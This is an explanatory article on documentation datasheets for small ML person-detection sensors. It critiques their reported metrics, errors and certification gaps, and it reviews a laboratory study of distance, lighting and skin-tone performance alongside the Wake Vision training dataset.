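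The two model entries are hard to compare because one model detects faces, the other classifies pictures by whether they contain a person, and each has its own test set. Useful Sensors reports a precision of 91.8%, meaning that about 92 of every 100 faces its model detects are really faces. The open-source detector's error rates imply a precision of about 76%. The template lets the maker choose among accuracy, precision and several other measures, so even two sensors that do the same job could have datasheets with no measure in common. The shared conformance tests that Warden and colleagues proposed in 2022 would fix this.

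The Person Sensor's datasheet gives the least evidence about the device's most sensitive function, face recognition. The company adapted the model using about 4,000 images of five people. A scatter plot shows how far apart the model places those five, but the datasheet doesn't report how often the model mistakes one person for another. The sensor can recognize up to eight people, three more than the plot covers.

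### Can a buyer trust it?

Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that a datasheet depends on the honesty and accuracy of whoever writes it. Their own examples show that honest writers can still make mistakes. The Person Sensor's privacy label lists no storage on the device, but the command table in the same document shows that the sensor keeps face identities by default, even without power. A buyer who read only the label would be misinformed about the most personal data the sensor handles.

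The open-source datasheet also has mistakes. It gives the sensor's size as 10 by 10 by 2 millimetres, while the paper gives 27.2 by 27.7 millimetres for the board. It also describes a training and test set containing only pictures of people. That can't be right, because the authors measured false alarms, which requires pictures without people. These look like slips, but the people who made them designed the template and had no product to sell.

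A datasheet can also go out of date. The Person Sensor's datasheet, revised in January 2024, describes version 1.0, although the redesigned version 2.0 came out at about the same time. A buyer of the new board couldn't rely on the old test results. Fixed firmware reduces this problem, since a sealed sensor will still match its datasheet years later, but the manufacturer has to produce a new datasheet each time the hardware changes.

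*TechOps* (2025) instead provides separate documentation templates for data, models and applications, which track a system's status throughout its life. Its worked examples include a construction-site safety system that uses live video and sensor readings. The templates suit software that its makers keep changing, but an ML sensor comes as one sealed part, so a single document for each version is probably enough.

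Outside review would catch many of these errors, but component makers usually publish their datasheets without it. Scientists can already have dataset documentation reviewed by publishing it as a "data paper" in a peer-reviewed journal. Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot (2025), in *On the Readiness of Scientific Data Papers*, analyse how well such papers meet the needs of machine learning researchers and regulators.

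Stewart and colleagues propose third-party certification. When they wrote, no organisation certified ML sensors and no standard existed for them. They suggested that an existing non-profit such as the TinyML Foundation could host a scheme. The 2022 paper had named Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products for safety, and Consumers' Union, the American consumer group. Kudelski Security's audit of the Person Sensor was a step towards certification, but without published findings or a common standard, a buyer can't tell what the sensor passed.

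Certifiers would also need clear claims to check. Both datasheets state compliance with RoHS, the EU's limits on lead and other hazardous substances, and with GDPR, its data protection law. A laboratory can measure the lead in a circuit board. But GDPR governs how organisations process personal data, so compliance depends partly on what the buyer does with the sensor's readings, and the maker can't promise that in advance.

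### Trade secrets

Warden and colleagues expected manufacturers to resist publishing their models and data, and suggested compromises. A company could publish the model's architecture and keep the trained parameters secret. Or it could keep the architecture and training data secret but give buyers a set of test pictures, so they could measure the model's performance themselves.

The Useful Sensors datasheet names the designs of the sensor's two models, RetinaFace for finding faces and DeepID for telling them apart, but the training data remain proprietary. Test pictures would be awkward to use with a sealed sensor because it can't receive pictures through its connector, so the buyer would have to display them on a screen in front of the camera. The company could supply a software copy of the model instead, but that might expose the parameters it wanted to protect. The maker would also choose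 the pictures, and could leave out the ones its model gets wrong.

A certifier could get around this by examining the secret dataset in confidence and publishing only its conclusions. The EU's Court of Justice adopted a similar arrangement in February 2025, in *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A credit-scoring company had cited commercial confidentiality when it refused to explain an automated decision to the person affected. The court ruled that such a company must show the disputed material to a regulator or a court, which then weighs the person's interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy. The ruling protects people subject to automated decisions, so it gives the buyer of a component no right to see a dataset.

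According to a University of Oxford law-blog post (2025), the EU's AI Act has no procedure for settling disputes of this kind, which encourages companies to withhold information by default. The Act's duties for high-risk systems, including technical documentation, have also been postponed to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). A detector that only switches on a lamp would probably not count as high-risk, so the Act would let its maker decide how much to disclose about the model.

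## What did testing two real person detectors show?

Stewart and colleagues tested their open-source person detector and the Person Sensor on volunteers to see how finished devices behave in a room. Both devices did worse at a distance and gave lower scores to people with darker skin. The study was small, and it could measure misses but not false alarms because a volunteer stood in front of the sensors in every trial the paper describes.

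### The open-source detector

Harvard's device, the PA1, combines a monochrome camera with Raspberry Pi's RP2040 microcontroller. The camera covers 87 degrees from side to side. The model scores a 96-by-96-pixel picture once a second, and a score above 0.52 counts as a detection.

The model is a MobileNetV1, which the authors adapted using Visual Wake Words, a set of about 123,000 photographs that Aakanksha Chowdhery, Warden and others released in 2019. A photograph counts as containing a person if the box around that person covers at least 0.5% of the frame, and the dataset leaves out photographs in which the person is smaller.

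The authors also estimated the detector's carbon footprint at about 2.34 kilograms of CO2-equivalent, roughly what a petrol car emits over a dozen kilometres. The estimate covers parts, model training, transport and three years of use. It omits the connectors and the voltage regulator, for which the authors found no data. The same method gives 2.82 kilograms for the Person Sensor.

These totals depend heavily on electricity use. Running continuously at 132 milliwatts, the open-source detector would use about 3.5 kilowatt-hours in three years. On a grid that emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would produce 1.4 kilograms, or 60% of the total. The authors either counted electricity under "power supply", one of the two largest items, or assumed a cleaner grid or lighter use. They call the figures representative approximations, so the difference between the two sensors may not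 mean much.

### The laboratory study

The team fixed three copies of the detector to a wall, 1.5 metres above the floor, in a room of about 7.6 by 9.4 metres. Blackout curtains kept out daylight, and a dimmer set the ceiling lights to about 208, 584 or 1,149 lux. At each light level, volunteers stood 1, 3 and 5 metres from the sensors, and the team averaged ten readings from each sensor. The volunteers had stated their gender beforehand and rated their own skin tone on the ten-shade Monk scale, which the team divided into light, medium and dark.

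That comes to 270 readings per person and more than 10,000 in total. But the detector takes one picture a second, so ten readings of someone standing still come from nearly identical pictures. The number of people matters more, and the paper reports it inconsistently, with 39 participants in the main text, 38 in a chart caption and 40 in the datasheet. The reported percentages fit only 38: 24 men and 14 women, with 18 people in the light group, 15 in the medium group and 5 in the dark group. The datasheet also gives the distances as 1.5, 4.5 and 7.5 metres, but the photograph of the room shows floor marks at 1, 3 and 5.

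Light made little difference. Performance fell sharply between 3 and 5 metres. The detector did slightly better on men than on women, and its scores were about 20% lower for people with darker skin.

The paper describes these results as accuracy, but Stewart and colleagues label the light and distance charts "confidence", and the datasheet also gives the skin-tone gap as confidence. Confidence is the model's score, whereas accuracy is how often the model is right at a given threshold. If a score of 0.95 falls by 20%, it is still 0.76, and a lamp connected to the sensor comes on as before. The same fall takes a score of 0.60 to 0.48, and the lamp stays off. A buyer therefore can't tell from an average score how many people the sensor would miss.

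The effect of distance is probably the easiest to explain. At five metres, the camera's view is about 9.5 metres wide. In a picture 96 pixels across, an adult half a metre wide and 1.7 metres tall is then about 5 pixels wide and 17 pixels high, or roughly 1% of the picture. At three metres, the same adult covers almost three times as much.

The authors think light mattered little because the room had high contrast, so a dim room with a cluttered background might give a different result. Brighter light might too, since the brightest setting tested was only about a ninth of the maximum in the datasheet.

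The skin-tone result justifies further investigation, but it isn't a reliable estimate of the bias. The darkest group had only five people, so one person scoring 50 points lower on a 100-point scale would lower the group's average by 10 points. In the light group, the same person would lower the average by less than 3 points. The authors also didn't record clothing, which they say may have had a significant effect. A dark jacket against a dark background, for example, could lower anyone's score.

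The lack of empty-room trials is a bigger problem, because a broken sensor that always reported a person with full confidence would have scored perfectly in this study. The only false alarm rate for the open-source detector still comes from stored pictures. The team could have tested empty rooms with little extra effort by leaving the sensors running between volunteers.

### The commercial sensor

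The Person Sensor was on the same wall. Its datasheet reports no loss of performance in dimmer light, a drop of around 10% at 3 to 5 metres, and scores about 10% lower for people with darker skin. The skin-tone result doesn't independently confirm the open-source detector's gap, because the same five people made up the darkest group for both detectors, presumably in the same clothes.

On these figures, the Person Sensor appears to work better at a distance, but Stewart and colleagues conclude that the open-source detector was better at detecting people further away and that the Person Sensor had the wider angle of detection. They also say that the two are hard to compare directly, because the Person Sensor looks for faces, with a threshold of about 0.6, while the open-source detector scores the whole picture. If someone turns their back, the Person Sensor has no face to find, but the open-source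 detector may still detect a person.

The Person Sensor's camera covers 110 degrees, so its pixels cover a wider scene. At five metres, a face is only two or three pixels wide in the 192-by-144 picture the model receives. A drop of only 10% is surprising at that size. The drop may be so small because the average includes only the faces the sensor found, since a face it missed would have no score.

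A fair test would convert both sensors' outputs to yes or no and set the thresholds so that both gave the same number of false alarms in empty rooms. The tester could then compare how many people each sensor missed. Some volunteers should sit, face away or stand partly out of view, and some of the empty rooms should contain coats and posters.

The test would also need more people. Even if a sensor detected all five people in the darkest group every time, it could still miss up to 45% of people with similar skin tones, at the usual 95% confidence level. To rule out a miss rate above 5%, a tester would need about 60 people in each group and no misses.

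Stored pictures could cover some of the variety that volunteers can't. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) describes a benchmark that Sony built from ethically sourced pictures to test the effects of demographics, camera hardware, lighting and distance. A tester could show a detector these pictures on a screen, as in the conformance tests that Warden and colleagues proposed.

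### A larger training set

Some of the detector's errors may come from its training data. Banbury, Njor and colleagues (2024), in *Wake Vision*, estimate that 7.8% of the labels in Visual Wake Words are wrong. Label errors reduce the accuracy of small models more than that of large ones. When the authors raised the error rate in a training set from 6.8% to 15%, their smallest model lost 1.3 percentage points of accuracy and their largest lost 0.5.

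Wake Vision is their replacement for Visual Wake Words. Reddi, Warden and Stewart co-wrote the paper with Banbury, Njor and others (2026), and the *Journal of Data-centric Machine Learning Research* published the revised version in April 2026. The larger of Wake Vision's two training sets has 5.76 million pictures, half of them with people. The authors describe this as close to 100 times as many pictures of people as in Visual Wake Words, but the figures in their table work out to about 80 times.

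The smaller set has 1.25 million pictures and cleaner labels, because people rather than software checked them. One model reached 80.8% accuracy when trained on the large set, 84.9% when trained on the small one, and 85.7% when trained on the large set and then the small one. The authors paid about $7,000 to have people relabel the test and validation pictures, which reduced their label error rate to 2.2%.

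Banbury and colleagues trained ten models twice, once on the smaller Wake Vision set and once on Visual Wake Words. On Wake Vision's test pictures, the Wake Vision versions were 1.1 to 6.6 percentage points more accurate. The biggest gain came from a model that needs 123.5 kilobytes of memory, less than half of what the open-source detector's chip has. But these test pictures come from the same source as Wake Vision's training pictures, which gives its models an advantage. On the Visual Wake Words test, seven of the Wake Vision versions were 0.2 to 1.9 points more accurate, and the three smallest were 4.3 to 5.6 points less accurate.

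The authors also tested performance under particular conditions. The table gives F1 scores, which combine misses and false alarms into one number, where 1 is perfect. Other people judged age and gender from the picture.

| Test pictures | Trained on Wake Vision | Trained on Visual Wake Words |
|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Medium distance | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Far | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Dark | 0.85 | 0.81 |
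| Normal light | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Bright | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Female | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Male | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Young | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Middle-aged | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Older | 0.94 | 0.89 |

Both sets of models did slightly better on women than on men, the reverse of the small difference in the laboratory. The benchmark has no test for skin tone, so it can't confirm or rule out the larger difference that Stewart and colleagues found.

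Distance is the main weakness. By default, Wake Vision's smaller training set leaves out people who cover less than 5% of the picture, ten times the cut-off in Visual Wake Words. With the open-source detector's camera, a standing adult a little over two metres away would already cover less than 5%. Retraining that detector on Wake Vision could therefore make it worse at the distances where it already performs poorly. Developers can change the cut-off, but when the authors tried 0.5%, performance fell in other conditions.

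Larger input pictures would probably help more. Banbury and colleagues found that giving a model bigger pictures and making its network wider had similar effects on overall accuracy, but bigger pictures helped much more with distant people. This supports the idea that the laboratory detector had too few pixels to work with at five metres. Banbury and colleagues also found that models with greyscale input, like that detector's, are more sensitive to bright light than colour models. The laboratory study didn't test very bright conditions.

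Like Visual Wake Words, Wake Vision may include people who didn't consent. Its pictures come from Flickr, where the uploaders licensed them for reuse. The dataset's documentation states that the people pictured consented, but adds that someone else may have uploaded a picture without their agreement. As far as the authors know, nobody notified the people in the pictures. Anyone who finds their picture in the dataset can request its removal by email.

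Unlike Visual Wake Words, the new dataset has an organisation to maintain it, the Edge AI Foundation, formerly the TinyML Foundation. Its 2025 competitions drew 67 participants. One entrant corrected labels automatically, cutting the large training set's error rate from 15.2% to 9.8%. A model trained on the corrected set reached 87.1% accuracy, up from 82.3%, mainly because it missed fewer people. Another entrant's model reached 76.7% accuracy with only 34.5 kilobytes of memory.
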